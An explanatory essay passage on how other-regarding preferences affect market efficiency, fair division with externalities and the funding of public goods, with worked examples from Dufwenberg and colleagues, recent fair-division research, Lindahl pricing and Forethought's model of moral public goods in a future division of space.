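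The society fails the condition because each person's gain hurts the other more than it helps the person who receives it. Suppose instead that the first person subtracts *s* times the second person's *m* from their own, and the second subtracts *t* times the first person's *m* from theirs. If extra goods raise the two *m*s by *x* and *y*, both people benefit when *x* is greater than *sy* and *y* is greater than *tx*. This is possible only if *s* times *t* is less than 1. One person can be as hateful as in the example, with *s* = 2, as long as *t* is below one half. A few spiteful people do not violate the condition if the people they hate are indifferent to them.

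Dufwenberg and colleagues regard the hateful society as pathological, and it is hard to think of neighbours who would rather all starve than all eat. But moral conflict could lead to the same result without hatred. In the earlier dispute over wild nature, each side might think that the other's use of half the universe does more harm than its own half does good. Both would then prefer that nobody settle any of the universe, but dividing it between them would lead to all of it being settled.

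### When the objection is to a particular good

The second welfare theorem is less secure when people care about more than well-being. The abstract of Dufwenberg and colleagues' published article states the result for preferences that depend on the final allocation of consumption, which would include Ana's. The proof in their 2009 draft covers only concern for others' well-being, and the example of Ana and Ben shows why that restriction matters.

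Whatever the value of *d*, extra resources could make both Ana and Ben better off, since Ben could take the extra good 1 and Ana the extra good 2. They therefore meet the condition as worded in the abstract. At *d* = 11, the deal in which Ana gives up all of good 1 for 0.3 of good 2 leads to an efficient allocation, but no starting endowments would lead a competitive market to it. Ana would keep good 2 and no good 1 only if good 1 cost at least three times as much as good 2, while Ben would keep any of good 1 only if good 2 cost at least three times as much as good 1. These conditions can't both hold, so at any prices at least one of them would want to trade back.

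The proof fails at its second step. A rearrangement can leave Ben's *m* unchanged and still matter to Ana, because she cares which goods he has. Redistribution can address unease about who is rich and who is poor, but it cannot by itself address strong objections to what people do with their shares.

### Gifts that nobody makes

Social monotonicity makes efficient outcomes reachable, but people may not reach them even when they are free to make gifts. In another example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, there is a single good. Two potential donors have one unit each, and a third person, who is selfish, has none. Each donor's satisfaction is their own consumption plus two thirds of the third person's. (The 2009 draft prints the donors' formulas with the subscripts swapped, so that each seems to value the other donor's consumption, but the argument works only if each values their own.)

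A donor who gives away a unit loses 1 and gains two thirds from the recipient's consumption, so neither donor gives anything, whatever the other does. Each donor then has a satisfaction of 1 and the recipient has 0. If both donors gave everything, the allocation would be (0, 2, 0), with the recipient in the middle, and all three would be better off. The recipient would have a satisfaction of 2, and each donor would have two thirds of 2, or about 1.33.

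Each donor benefits from the other's gift as much as from their own, so a unit given is worth 1.33 to the two donors together but only 0.67 to the one who gives it. The altruists in the earlier example avoided this problem because the rich one was the only possible donor and gained from giving on their own. Here the donors need a binding agreement that both will give.

### Caring what others could afford

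For cases where people also care about each other's opportunities, Dufwenberg and colleagues use a condition called the redistributional loser property. It holds if, at given prices, any redistribution of income would leave at least one person worse off, even after counting how people feel about each other's budgets. The market outcome is then efficient at those prices. Otherwise, some transfer would help at least one person and hurt nobody.

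This nearly restates efficiency, but it reduces the question to one about income. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the condition holds in large populations for several standard formulas for altruism, envy and dislike of inequality, provided that these concerns are not too strong. The person who loses the most income from a redistribution then always ends up worse off. The more an extra dollar is worth to the poor than to the rich, the weaker these concerns must be, until only selfish preferences meet the condition.

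Suppose everyone is selfish except one person, who wants others to have fewer options. After trade, a law could forbid people to buy anything other than what they have already bought. Their consumption would stay the same and that person would be happier, so the market outcome would not be efficient in the ordinary sense. Dufwenberg and colleagues exclude this case by comparing only sets of options that people could have at the market's prices. This restriction makes their theorem useful for studying inequality, but it also sets aside a nosy preference of the kind that makes private shares controversial.

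Dufwenberg and colleagues acknowledge that, even with this restriction, the property conflicts with much real charity. They describe a population that is half rich and half poor, in which the poor are selfish and the rich also care about the average opportunities of everyone else. Suppose each rich person has 1 unit of the only good, each poor person has 0.04, and *m* is the square root of what a person has. Suppose also that the rich give the average *m* of others as much weight as their own. If every rich person gives 0.05 to a different poor person, a rich person's *m* falls from 1 to about 0.975, and a poor person's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. In a large population, the average for others rises from about 0.6 to 0.637. Each rich person therefore loses about 0.025 from having less and gains about 0.037 from others having more.

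One rich person among a hundred rich and a hundred poor would also lose 0.025 by giving alone, but would raise the average by only 0.0005. The market therefore leaves everyone where they started, however many people there are. If everyone had started with equal shares, no such transfer would be worth making, because the giver would lose more *m* than the recipient gained. Efficiency is therefore part of the case for equal starting shares. This case weakens if people also bring very unequal wealth to the market, as they would under the space proposals in *AI 2040*.

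### Whether an equilibrium exists at all

All of this assumes that equilibrium prices exist. They do with separable preferences, under the usual conditions, because the selfish version of the economy has them. Balasko (2013), in *Social demand functions in general equilibrium*, proves that they also exist when what people buy depends on one another's wealth, however strong the effect, although neither welfare theorem carries over.

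Gifts make matters harder. Donato, Sperati and Villanacci (2025), in *Opportunity-based other-regarding preferences in general equilibrium*, report that individuals in the United States gave $374.4 billion to charity in 2023, so a model of people who care about others should probably allow for gifts. Their model builds on a 1988 model by Laurence Kranich and lets people make binding promises to transfer goods to each other. These people care about others' shares of total wealth, because if they cared about wealth in money terms, their satisfaction would change whenever all prices doubled. Donato and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, including an upper limit on how much anyone may promise.

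Without the limit, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two people each own one unit of a good, and each wants the other to end up with 60 per cent of the total, or 1.2 units. Each would like to give the other 0.2. But if both promise 0.2, the gifts cancel, so each raises the promise to 0.4, and those gifts cancel as well. In equilibrium, each promise would have to exceed the other by 0.2, which is impossible. Donato and colleagues call this "insatiable altruism" and show that it arises in a whole range of simple two-person economies.

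The escalation stops if nobody may promise more than they own, but neither person gets what they want. Both promise their whole unit, and each ends up with the other's unit.

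## How spillovers defeat fairness

Neither efficiency nor the usual definitions of envy-freeness and the fair-share guarantee account for how badly Ana fares after trade. The two fairness definitions measure a person's satisfaction only by their own bundle, so economists and computer scientists have proposed new versions. These versions set different thresholds for how large *d* must be before the outcome is unfair.

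### Envy when both bundles change

By the original envy test, Ana never envies Ben after they trade, because she prefers good 1 to good 2. But if she took good 2, Ben would no longer have it, and she would no longer lose *d*. Whether she would rather be in Ben's position depends on what Ben would hold instead.

Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, argues for a full exchange of bundles. An allocation is swap-envy-free if nobody would prefer the allocation that results from swapping bundles with one other person. If Ana and Ben swap after trade, Ana gets 1 from good 2 and doesn't mind Ben having good 1. Without the swap she gets 3 − *d*, so she envies Ben if *d* exceeds 2.

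The swap test detects a spillover only if swapping would change it. Suppose Ana instead loses *d* for every unit of any good Ben holds, because she objects to how he lives and he would live the same way with any resources. She still gets 3 − *d* after trade, but a swap would now leave her with 1 − *d*, so she doesn't envy Ben, however large *d* is.

The test also doesn't cover exchanges between other people. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a single item must go to one of three people. The first person gains 1 if the second gets it, and nobody cares about anything else. Giving it to the third person creates no envy, because the first would gain nothing by swapping with anyone. Yet the first person would like the other two to swap. Swap stability, a stricter condition that *Externalities in Chore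 Division* (2023) credits to Branzei and colleagues, rules this allocation out because it requires that nobody would gain from a swap between any two people.

### Three benchmarks for a fair share

Let Vᵢ(*j*, *x*) be the value to person *i* of person *j*'s holding item *x*. Most of the research assumes that these values are additive, so a person's satisfaction is the sum of these values over all items. Ana's formula has this form. Additive values cannot represent an envious person who loses only while others are ahead, or a believer who is unsatisfied if there is even one unbeliever.

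Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are dividing several items, and one item is worth 6 to Ana if she gets it, 0 if Cara gets it and −3 if Ben gets it. How much this item adds to Ana's fair share depends on the benchmark used to define that share.

Branzei, Procaccia and Zhang introduced extended proportionality in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*. Under this standard, each of *n* people is entitled to at least 1/*n* of the satisfaction they would have if every item went to the person they would most like to have it. Ana would most like to have this item herself, which would give her a satisfaction of 6. With three people, the item therefore adds 6/3 = 2 to the minimum she is entitled to.

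*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin, 2018) proposes the average share, which averages a person's value for each item over everyone who might hold it. If Ana values an item at 6, 0 or −3 depending on which of three people holds it, the item adds (6 + 0 − 3)/3 = 1 to her average share. A lottery that gave each item to a random person would give Ana her average share in expectation. If goods are divisible and their value is proportional to the amount held, an equal split would also give her the average share, so meeting it is the same as meeting the fair-share guarantee.

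Aziz and colleagues propose the general fair share, which starts from a person's value for each item when the worst holder has it and adds 1/*n* of the gap between that value and her value when the best holder has it. For Ana, the item adds −3 + 9/3 = 0. She would expect this much if she had a one-in-three chance of deciding who got the item and an enemy decided otherwise. The definition also works for common decisions, in which nobody receives an item. An allocation that gives everyone their average share also gives them their general fair share, and the two benchmarks are identical when there are two people.

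### Ana and Ben after trade

Trade leaves both goods whole, so each can count as one item. Ana's favorite outcome is having both, which would give her 4, so extended proportionality requires that she get 2. Her average share is 3/2 for good 1 and (1 − *d*)/2 for good 2, or 2 − *d*/2 in total. Ben gets 3 and passes every test.

| *d* | Ana after trade | Ana after a swap | Ana's average share | Extended proportionality requires | Tests that fail |
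|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Extended proportionality |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | All |
| 8 | −5 | 1 | −2 | 2 | All |

Extended proportionality fails once *d* exceeds 1, and the average share fails once *d* exceeds 2. Swap-envy begins at the same point as the average share fails because, with two people, the average share is always halfway between a person's satisfaction now and their satisfaction after a swap.

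Ghodsi and colleagues prefer the average share because extended proportionality responds too little to spillovers. Ana's case supports this, since extended proportionality requires 2 whatever *d* is. They also call the average share the more demanding of the two, but they consider only positive spillovers. When spillovers are harmful, as Ana's are, extended proportionality can be more demanding.

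The insensitivity also has an advantage. If Ana objects to how Ben lives and not to a particular good, her average share falls to 2 − *d*. Trade gives her 3 − *d*, so it always meets the average share, though it fails extended proportionality once *d* exceeds 1. That standard, however, may be impossible to meet. In the original example, no division of the two goods gives both Ana and Ben at least 2 once *d* exceeds 2, even if each good is fully divisible. The average share seems the better standard for a settlement that everyone has to accept, because an equal split of divisible goods always meets it.

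### How trade makes an equal split unfair

Before Ana and Ben trade, they hold identical bundles, so a swap would change nothing and the equal split is swap-envy-free for every *d*. Trade raises Ana's *m* from 2 to 3, but it also gives Ben another half unit of good 2, which lowers her satisfaction by *d*/2. If *d* is above 2, the trade leaves her worse off. Undoing it would reduce Ben's satisfaction from 3 to 2, so when *d* is between 2 and 8 the outcome is efficient but unfair.

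With only two people, Ana could refuse to sell. In the earlier market with a hundred Anas and a hundred Bens, where each Ana minds the Bens' average holding of good 2, refusing would not help her much. Suppose *d* is 5. An Ana who sells her half unit of good 2 and buys good 1 gains 1 in *m*. Her sale raises the Bens' average holding by only 0.005, so she loses only 0.025 from that rise, and she sells. When all hundred Anas sell, each gains 1 and loses 2.5.

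The swap test does not detect this harm. If one Ana swapped bundles with one Ben, the Bens' average holding would fall by just 0.01, so she would envy him only if *d* were above 200. Her average share is still 2 − *d*/2, and trade still leaves her with less than that once *d* exceeds 2. The average share is a much more useful test for a division among billions of people, where most spillovers would come from large groups rather than one neighbour.

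Fairness and efficiency are compatible in the two-person example. At *d* = 5, Ana could hold all of good 1 and a quarter of good 2, with Ben holding the rest. This division is efficient and gives Ana −0.5 and Ben 2.25. If they swapped, Ana would get the same and Ben would get 1.75, so neither envies the other. For every *d*, some division is both efficient and swap-envy-free, but trade from equal shares does not lead to it once *d* exceeds 2.

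Such a division takes more from Ben the more Ana minds. Her minimum share of good 2 is zero when *d* is 2, a quarter when *d* is 5 and a third when *d* is 8. The swap test gives the same result whether *d* measures smoke damage or disapproval of what Ben does in private. In the first case this minimum looks like compensation, but in the second Ben loses part of his share because someone else dislikes his choices.

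### Items that cannot be divided

If neither good can be divided, Ana and Ben have only four possible allocations, and none is swap-envy-free once *d* exceeds 2. Researchers who study indivisible items therefore settle for a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item. An allocation meets this standard if, whenever one person envies another, ignoring a single item would end the envy. Ana and Ben's allocation after trade meets it for every *d*, because Ana would not want to swap if good 2 did not exist.

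Without spillovers, an allocation that is envy-free up to one item always exists. When values are additive and everyone likes every item, people can reach one by taking turns to pick. Anyone who picks before Ben in each round likes their own pick at least as much as his, so they don't envy him. Someone who picks after Ben may envy him, but only because of his first pick, since each of their picks comes before his next one.

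With spillovers, a person may have no single favourite to pick. Suppose Ben would burn the coal in a coalfield upwind of Ana, and Cara would clear a forest that Ana loves. Compared with Ben's having it, Ana most wants the coalfield, but compared with Cara's having it, she most wants the forest. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, express this with the formula

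vᵢⱼ(*x*) = Vᵢ(*i*, *x*) − Vᵢ(*j*, *x*),

which measures how much better it is for person *i* to hold item *x* than for person *j* to hold it.

If *i* and *j* swap bundles, *i* gains vᵢⱼ(*x*) for each item received and loses vᵢⱼ(*x*) for each item given up. Everyone else's items don't move, so they cancel out. So *i* envies *j* exactly when *j*'s bundle has a higher total value under vᵢⱼ than *i*'s own. For Ana, this value is 3 for good 1 and 1 + *d* for good 2, so the threshold is again 2. The formula turns a problem with spillovers into one without them, except that each person now has a separate set of item values for comparisons with each other person.

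With two people, each has only one yardstick, so spillovers add no difficulty. For this case, Aziz and colleagues show how to find an allocation that is envy-free up to one item. *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2024) identifies cases with more people that also reduce to the ordinary problem. In one, Ana loses a fixed fraction of an item's value to her whenever Ben has it, and a different fixed fraction whenever Cara has it, so her yardsticks differ only in scale. The hard cases are like the coalfield and the forest, where her objection depends on both the item and the owner. Disputes over space could easily be like this, because different owners would use the same galaxy differently.

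For three people, Aziz and colleagues proved that a fair division always exists, but their proof covers only cases where every value is 0 or 1 and nobody would rather that someone else had an item. They reduced the problem to cases with at most 12 items and had a computer check each one. Deligkas and colleagues conjectured that a fair division always exists for any number of people when every value is 0 or 1.

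### The square-root bound

Connor and colleagues disproved the conjecture in January 2026. With spillovers, an allocation that is envy-free up to one item may not exist, even when all values are 0 or 1. For *n* people, they proved that an allocation that is envy-free up to a number of items of the order of √*n* always exists, and that no general guarantee can be much better.

Both proofs use discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a collection can be divided by many measures at once. Dividing a million identical items into two piles by tossing coins typically leaves each pile about 500 items away from half. Careful choices can instead keep the error to the order of the square root of the number of measures, however many items there are.

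The proof that a fair enough allocation exists has three steps.

1. For each person's bundle, list the *n* − 1 yardsticks that this person uses to compare themselves with others, and the *n* − 1 that others use to compare themselves with this person.
2. Divide the items so that each bundle contains close to 1/*n* of the total on every yardstick in its list. A theorem by Manurangsi and Meka keeps the error to the order of √*n*.
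3. The yardstick vᵢⱼ is in the lists for both *i*'s bundle and *j*'s, so the two bundles are nearly equal by that yardstick. Ignoring a number of items of the order of √*n* ends any envy that remains.

The second step is complicated because one item may matter far more than many others combined, and some items may be burdens. Connor and colleagues therefore replace each yardstick with four, which treat large and small benefits and burdens separately.

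The proof that no much better guarantee is possible uses (*n* − 1)/2 overlapping sets of items, with two people assigned to each set. One of the two counts only the items in the set in comparisons with person 1, and only the items outside it in comparisons with anyone else. The other does the reverse. Person 1 counts every item equally. If everyone is nearly free of envy, person 1's bundle must contain close to 1/*n* of every set. Using discrepancy theory, the sets can be chosen so that no bundle does this with an error much smaller than √*n*. A variant of the construction works even if the only spillovers come from what person 1 holds, so one widely resented or admired owner is enough to rule out a much better guarantee.

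This result concerns the worst case, and its constants are small. Connor and colleagues' formula rules out envy-freeness up to one item only when there are more than about 18,000 people, and they leave open whether there is a small counterexample. For nine billion people, the formula gives about 700 items. Their construction uses on the order of *n*² items, so an average bundle would contain billions of items and 700 of them would hardly matter. But the guarantee is also weak if people receive only a few valuable things each. Someone with fewer than about 95,000 items, the square root of nine billion, could have to ignore their whole bundle.

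### Guaranteeing a fraction of the maximin share

The maximin share, a more modest standard for indivisible items, is the most a person could secure by dividing the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. Even without spillovers, it may be impossible to give everyone their maximin share, but when all items are desirable, everyone can always get at least three quarters of it.

Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2022), in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*, prove that with harmful spillovers no fraction of the maximin share can be guaranteed, however small. In their simple model, a person who misses out on an item suffers the same loss whoever gets it. Suppose a woman's utility would be −99 if others held everything, and her maximin bundle would raise it by 100. Her maximin share is then 1. Guaranteeing her half of that share would still require an improvement of 99.5, only half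 a per cent less.

Mishra and colleagues' counterexample uses the same idea. It starts from a known case without spillovers in which three people divide 12 goods and cannot all get their maximin share. They then add losses that lower each person's maximin share to just above zero. Even guaranteeing everyone a value of at least zero would then require giving everyone their original maximin share, which is impossible.

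The failure comes from taking a fraction of a number whose zero point is arbitrary. If the woman starts at −99, half the improvement would leave her at −49, and Mishra and colleagues show that existing methods can guarantee fractions of the improvement. Positive spillovers cause less trouble. Ghodsi and colleagues study people who benefit from what their friends receive. They adapt the maximin share by assuming that one person makes the bundles and others then hand them out in the way that is worst for that person. If each person's own bundle carries at least 80 per cent of the weight in their total benefit, some allocation gives everyone at least 40 per cent of this adapted share.

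### Divisible goods, money and honesty

Divisible resources avoid much of this difficulty. Aziz and colleagues note that fair allocations can then exist without relaxing the fairness criterion, even with spillovers. Galaxies are indivisible only if the rules forbid joint ownership or splitting, so a settlement could avoid the square-root problem by allowing fractional claims.

Money can do the same for items that really are indivisible. Velez proves that swap-envy-free allocations of indivisible goods and money exist for a broad class of preferences about others, including dislike of inequality. Suppose *d* is 3 and money is worth the same to Ana and Ben. If Ben keeps good 2 and pays Ana anything between 0.5 and 1, neither will want to swap. Once *d* exceeds 4, no payment works unless the goods also change hands.

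All these remedies require someone to know *d*. Ana's purchases do not reveal it, so she would have to report it herself, and she has a reason to exaggerate if a higher figure brings her more of good 2 or a larger payment. Li, Zhang and Zhang study this problem for divisible resources in *Truthful Cake Cutting Mechanisms with Externalities* and find limits on what truthful methods can achieve. For indivisible items, Connor and colleagues have a method that gives nobody a reason to lie. It divides the items into bundles that everyone values nearly equally and assigns them at random. The guarantee weakens from the order of √*n* items to the order of *n*, and each person can expect exactly their average share whatever anyone reports. Without spillovers, Ana and Ben would each expect 2, whereas trade would have given them 3 each.

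## Public goods: why private shares underfund what everyone values

Ana objects to what Ben holds, so by her standards trade leaves him with too much of good 2. Private owners, by contrast, provide too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it has little reason to count the benefit to others. The loss can be very large, because it grows with the number of people who would have benefited.

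### How much of a public good is efficient

Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A person's marginal benefit is the most money they would give up for one more unit of the good. If everyone's marginal benefits add up to more than the unit costs, each person could pay slightly less than their own marginal benefit, and together they could buy the unit and all gain. If the marginal benefits add up to less than the cost, buying one unit fewer would save enough money to compensate everyone for its loss. An amount can therefore be efficient only if

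MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MC is the cost of one more unit. A person who buys alone stops when their own marginal benefit equals the cost, and so leaves out the rest of the sum.

The lecture notes *Lindahl Equilibrium* describe five homeowners on a lake who want fewer mosquitoes. Spray costs $40 a tank. After *x* tanks in a week, another tank is worth 30 − *x* dollars to Amy, 27 − *x* to Bev, 24 − *x* to Cat, 21 − *x* to Dee and 18 − *x* to Eve. These values add up to 120 − 5*x*, which equals the $40 price when *x* is 16. But even the first tank is worth only $30 to Amy, who wants it most, so nobody buys any. Sixteen tanks would have cost $640 and been worth $1,280 to the five homeowners.

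The condition applies to the benefit and cost of the last tank, not to the totals. At 32 tanks, total benefit equals total cost, so the homeowners as a group would gain nothing from spraying. A footnote in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines the social optimum in terms of totals, apparently by mistake.

Samuelson's critics doubted that many goods fit his theory. J. Daniel Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts Stephen Enke's objection that highways and hospitals serve each user better when others don't use them. Samuelson conceded that his model described an extreme case. Moral public goods are close to that extreme, since one person's satisfaction that a species survives doesn't reduce anyone else's.

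Redistributing wealth does not necessarily increase the amount people contribute to a public good. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves that a small redistribution among people who already contribute leaves total contributions unchanged. Someone who loses a dollar contributes a dollar less, the person who receives it contributes a dollar more, and both consume what they did before. Larger redistributions can change the total because they change who contributes.

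### Personal prices and the reason to understate

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person a different price for the same public good. Everyone would get the same amount and pay a price equal to their own marginal benefit, whereas in an ordinary market everyone faces the same price and chooses how much to buy. At 16 tanks, the five homeowners' prices add up to the $40 that a tank costs, and at those prices every homeowner asks for 16.

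| Homeowner | Price per tank | Payment for 16 tanks | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | $14 | $224 | $352 | $128 |
| Bev | $11 | $176 | $304 | $128 |
| Cat | $8 | $128 | $256 | $128 |
| Dee | $5 | $80 | $208 | $128 |
| Eve | $2 | $32 | $160 | $128 |

The net gains are equal only because the five benefits decline at the same rate. In general, a Lindahl equilibrium is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than without the public good, so it does for public goods much of what trade does for private ones. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods* (2025) connects it to the core, a further kind of fairness in which no group could make all its members better off by withdrawing and spending only its own money.

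The scheme relies on each person's report of what the good is worth to them. Suppose Amy understates the value of each tank to her by $10. The reported values then add up to 110 − 5*x*, so the association buys 14 tanks and charges Amy nothing. Her net gain rises from $128 to $238, while each of her neighbours' falls to $98. If all five understate by $10, they get only six tanks and gain $78 each. If they understate by $16, they get none.

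Samuelson thought this made Lindahl's idea unworkable. In a large market for apples, no single buyer can lower the price much, but a Lindahl price is set separately for each person, so that person's report affects it however many others there are. A larger population makes lying more tempting, because a person who understates how much they value the good still lowers their own bill but has less effect on how much the group buys.

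Economists have designed mechanisms that give people a reason to report truthfully what a public good is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes the Groves-Clarke mechanism, in which each person bids what the good is worth to them minus their part of the cost. The group buys the good if the bids add up to at least zero, and each person then receives a payment equal to the sum of everyone else's bids. Each person's total is then their own true net value plus the others' bids, so a lie can change the group's decision only to one that is worse for the liar. But the mechanism is expensive to run. If two people each bid 25, the organiser must pay out 50, which is the good's entire net benefit. With *n* people, the payments come to *n* − 1 times the net benefit, which would be absurd for billions of people. Other versions avoid paying people but waste some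 of the money they collect.

### Moral public goods

Milton Friedman applied this reasoning to charity in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). People might be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Harold Hochman and James Rodgers developed the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), arguing that transfers to the poor can benefit the people who pay for them.

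Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, gives an example with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin does 10,000 times more for a peasant than for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value giving a coin at only a hundredth of its cost. If a tax makes every noble give one coin, the peasants receive a thousand coins, and each noble values the result at ten times what they paid.

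Christiano says that the nobles would prefer a 90 per cent income tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone. By the numbers in his example, they would only slightly prefer this to no tax. Their favourite rate is about 45 per cent, at which the two classes have equal total incomes. Christiano thinks the argument supports redistribution of around 50 per cent, not 99.

The example holds for a wide range of generosity. The nobles would favour at least a small tax even if they cared only a tenth as much about the peasants as they do in the example, and they would not give on their own unless they cared a hundred times as much. These two levels differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. In a country with millions of taxpayers, they would differ by a factor of millions.

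It is less clear whether real people reason like these nobles. Christiano expects large countries to give a larger share of their income to foreign aid than small ones, because a large country's decision does more to reduce world poverty. One reader objected that small countries such as Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden are among the most generous donors relative to income. Reputation or habit may explain aid better than a calculation of how much good it does.

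As in the earlier example of rich and poor, people who start with equal shares have little reason to give to one another. But equal shares would not fund wider aims, such as protecting animals, pursuing science or preventing extinction.

### Ten billion owners and one shared good

Forethought models this problem in a future society of 10 billion people with total wealth of $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. People can spend money on three things. Basics, such as food and shelter, become less valuable the more one has. Private projects, such as simulations of oneself, matter only to their owner. The third is a shared good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people, which everyone values wherever it exists. If a person spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* on private projects, and everyone together spends *g* on the shared good, that person's satisfaction is

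u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

A dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to its owner, 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. An owner who doesn't coordinate with others therefore spends nothing on the shared good. After *x* dollars of spending on basics, the marginal value of another dollar is 1/(2√x). This falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400, so the owner spends the remaining $9,600 on private projects.

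This is inefficient by Samuelson's condition. A dollar for the shared good is worth 5 × 10⁻¹² to each of 10 billion people, or 0.05 in total, twice what the owner gets from spending it on private projects. If everyone agrees to spend alike, then when each person gives a dollar, the shared good receives $10 billion and each person gains 0.05. Each person then does best to spend only $100 on basics, the point at which another dollar of basics is also worth 0.05, and $9,900 on the shared good.

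| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Satisfaction per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 | 260 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

The formula gives the totals in the last column, 20 + 240 without coordination and 10 + 495 with it. Someone who keeps spending on private projects while everyone else funds the shared good gets 20 + 240 + 495, or 755, so there is a temptation to free-ride.

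A single ruler who owned everything would spend $400 on basics, the rest on private projects and nothing on the shared good. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, provided people can coordinate. In this model, coordination leads to spending on the shared good only if the population exceeds 5 billion. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, in which case much smaller groups would be enough.

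These gains can be far larger than those from blending two people's values in a single society. If each of two owners could fully satisfy the other's values as well as their own, trade would at most double what each of them gets. A hundredfold gain from blending would require a society nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Funding a shared good requires only one common aim, and the gains keep growing as more people join.

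### If people spend differently

The result depends on people valuing each addition to their private projects, or to the shared good, as much as the last one. Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Very rich people would soon satisfy their limited wants and spend the rest on unlimited ones. People with limited wants may also prefer secure resources near Earth, and trade away distant and riskier ones to people whose wants have no limit. These reasons concern the far future, and Forethought is very unsure what people will want by then.

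People today seem to behave differently. When they learn that a charity achieves far more than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. If people always spent 5 per cent of their wealth on shared goods, the total in Forethought's example would be $5 trillion, whether or not they coordinated. A single ruler who owned everything and had the same habit would also spend $5 trillion.

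A fixed percentage may mean that people value their own giving and not just what it achieves. Evidence from public radio in the United States also suggests this. If donors cared only about a station's total funding, a dollar from the government would reduce private gifts by about a dollar, but studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found a reduction of only 12 to 19 cents. To the extent that people care about their own giving, the shared good is partly a private one, and the gains from coordination may be smaller than in Forethought's model.

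Diminishing returns weaken the case for dividing resources more than they weaken the case for coordination. Suppose 100 people own one unit each, and each person's satisfaction is √x + √g, where x is their private consumption and g is total spending on a shared good. This is a case of the formulas in Forethought's appendix. A ruler who owned all 100 units would spend 50 on the shared good. The hundred owners would spend about 1 unit in total without coordination and about 99 with it. The ruler spends more than the uncoordinated owners because extra private consumption soon adds less to the ruler's satisfaction, while each small owner still has urgent private wants. An equal division without any means of coordination can therefore fund a shared good less than a dictatorship would, though a dictator would fund only what the dictator valued.

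One ruler can even spend more on a shared good than many coordinated people would. Suppose each person wants only one unit for private use. With 1,000 units in total, a ruler would keep one and could spend 999 on the shared good. If there are instead 100 coordinated people, and each would rather keep a private unit than have everyone's private units go to the shared good, they will keep 100 units and spend 900. This exception matters less as resources grow, because everyone's limited private wants then take up a smaller share of the total.

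### Shared goods that some people dislike

When people coordinate, they fund whatever a large enough group of them values in common. In one of Forethought's examples, a billion nationalists value a dollar spent on their nation a hundredth as much as a dollar spent on themselves, and a dollar spent on the good that all 10 billion people share a ten-thousandth as much. Coordinating with each other multiplies the value of a nationalist's dollar by 10 million (1 billion × 0.01), while coordinating with everyone multiplies it by 1 million (10 billion × 0.0001), so the nationalists will fund their nation.

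A coalition might also fund something outsiders find worthless or bad. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature reserves in space, but expects such cases to matter less than the gains, because most people's values do not directly oppose each other. A group that coordinates could also become easier to threaten with something all its members dislike.

The harm to a minority could be severe. Suppose 9 billion people in the main example fund the shared good, while the other billion dislike it as strongly as the rest like it. The coalition would spend about $89 trillion. Each dissenter could still spend their own $10,000 privately but would end up at about −184, compared with 260 without coordination.

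Lindahl's scheme would charge the dissenters a negative price, so the coalition would pay them. If the coalition gave them about $15 trillion of its $89 trillion, they would return to 260, and the supporters would still have about 381 each. But supporters would then have a reason to pose as dissenters.

### Taxes and votes

Forethought regards taxation as the best available way to fund moral public goods. A government, or a small number of governments, would keep the power to tax citizens and spend the money on goods those citizens vote for. Everyone would have to pay, so nobody could free-ride.

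A government can choose reasonably well without knowing exactly what people want. Suppose the lake homeowners split the price of each tank equally, at $8 each, and vote on how many to buy. Amy wants 22 tanks, Bev 19, Cat 16, Dee 13 and Eve 10. A majority prefers 16 to any other number, and nobody gains by lying about their favourite. The efficient number is also 16, but only because the five values are evenly spread around Cat's. If Amy's first tank were worth $60 to her instead of $30, the efficient number would rise to 22, but the vote would still produce 16 because votes count how many people want more of something, not how much they want it. Forethought acknowledges that even democracies may leave a minority's public goods unfunded while taxing that minority for goods it does not care about.

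Taxes can also discourage work and investment. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that Samuelson's rule in its simple form applies to taxes without such side effects. A division of space has an advantage because nobody has to produce the galaxies. A settlement could reserve some of them for public goods before handing out equal shares, without reducing the total supply.

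### Norms

Social norms are an alternative to force. Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, suggests that people give a public good 100 times what they would gain if its funding rose by 1 per cent. On the lake, 1 per cent of 16 tanks is 0.16 of a tank, worth $2.24 to Amy at her marginal value of $14. A hundred times this is $224, exactly her Lindahl payment. People who follow the rule honestly pay their Lindahl prices, so the total is efficient if everyone does. But people still have reasons to understate their gains or ignore the rule.

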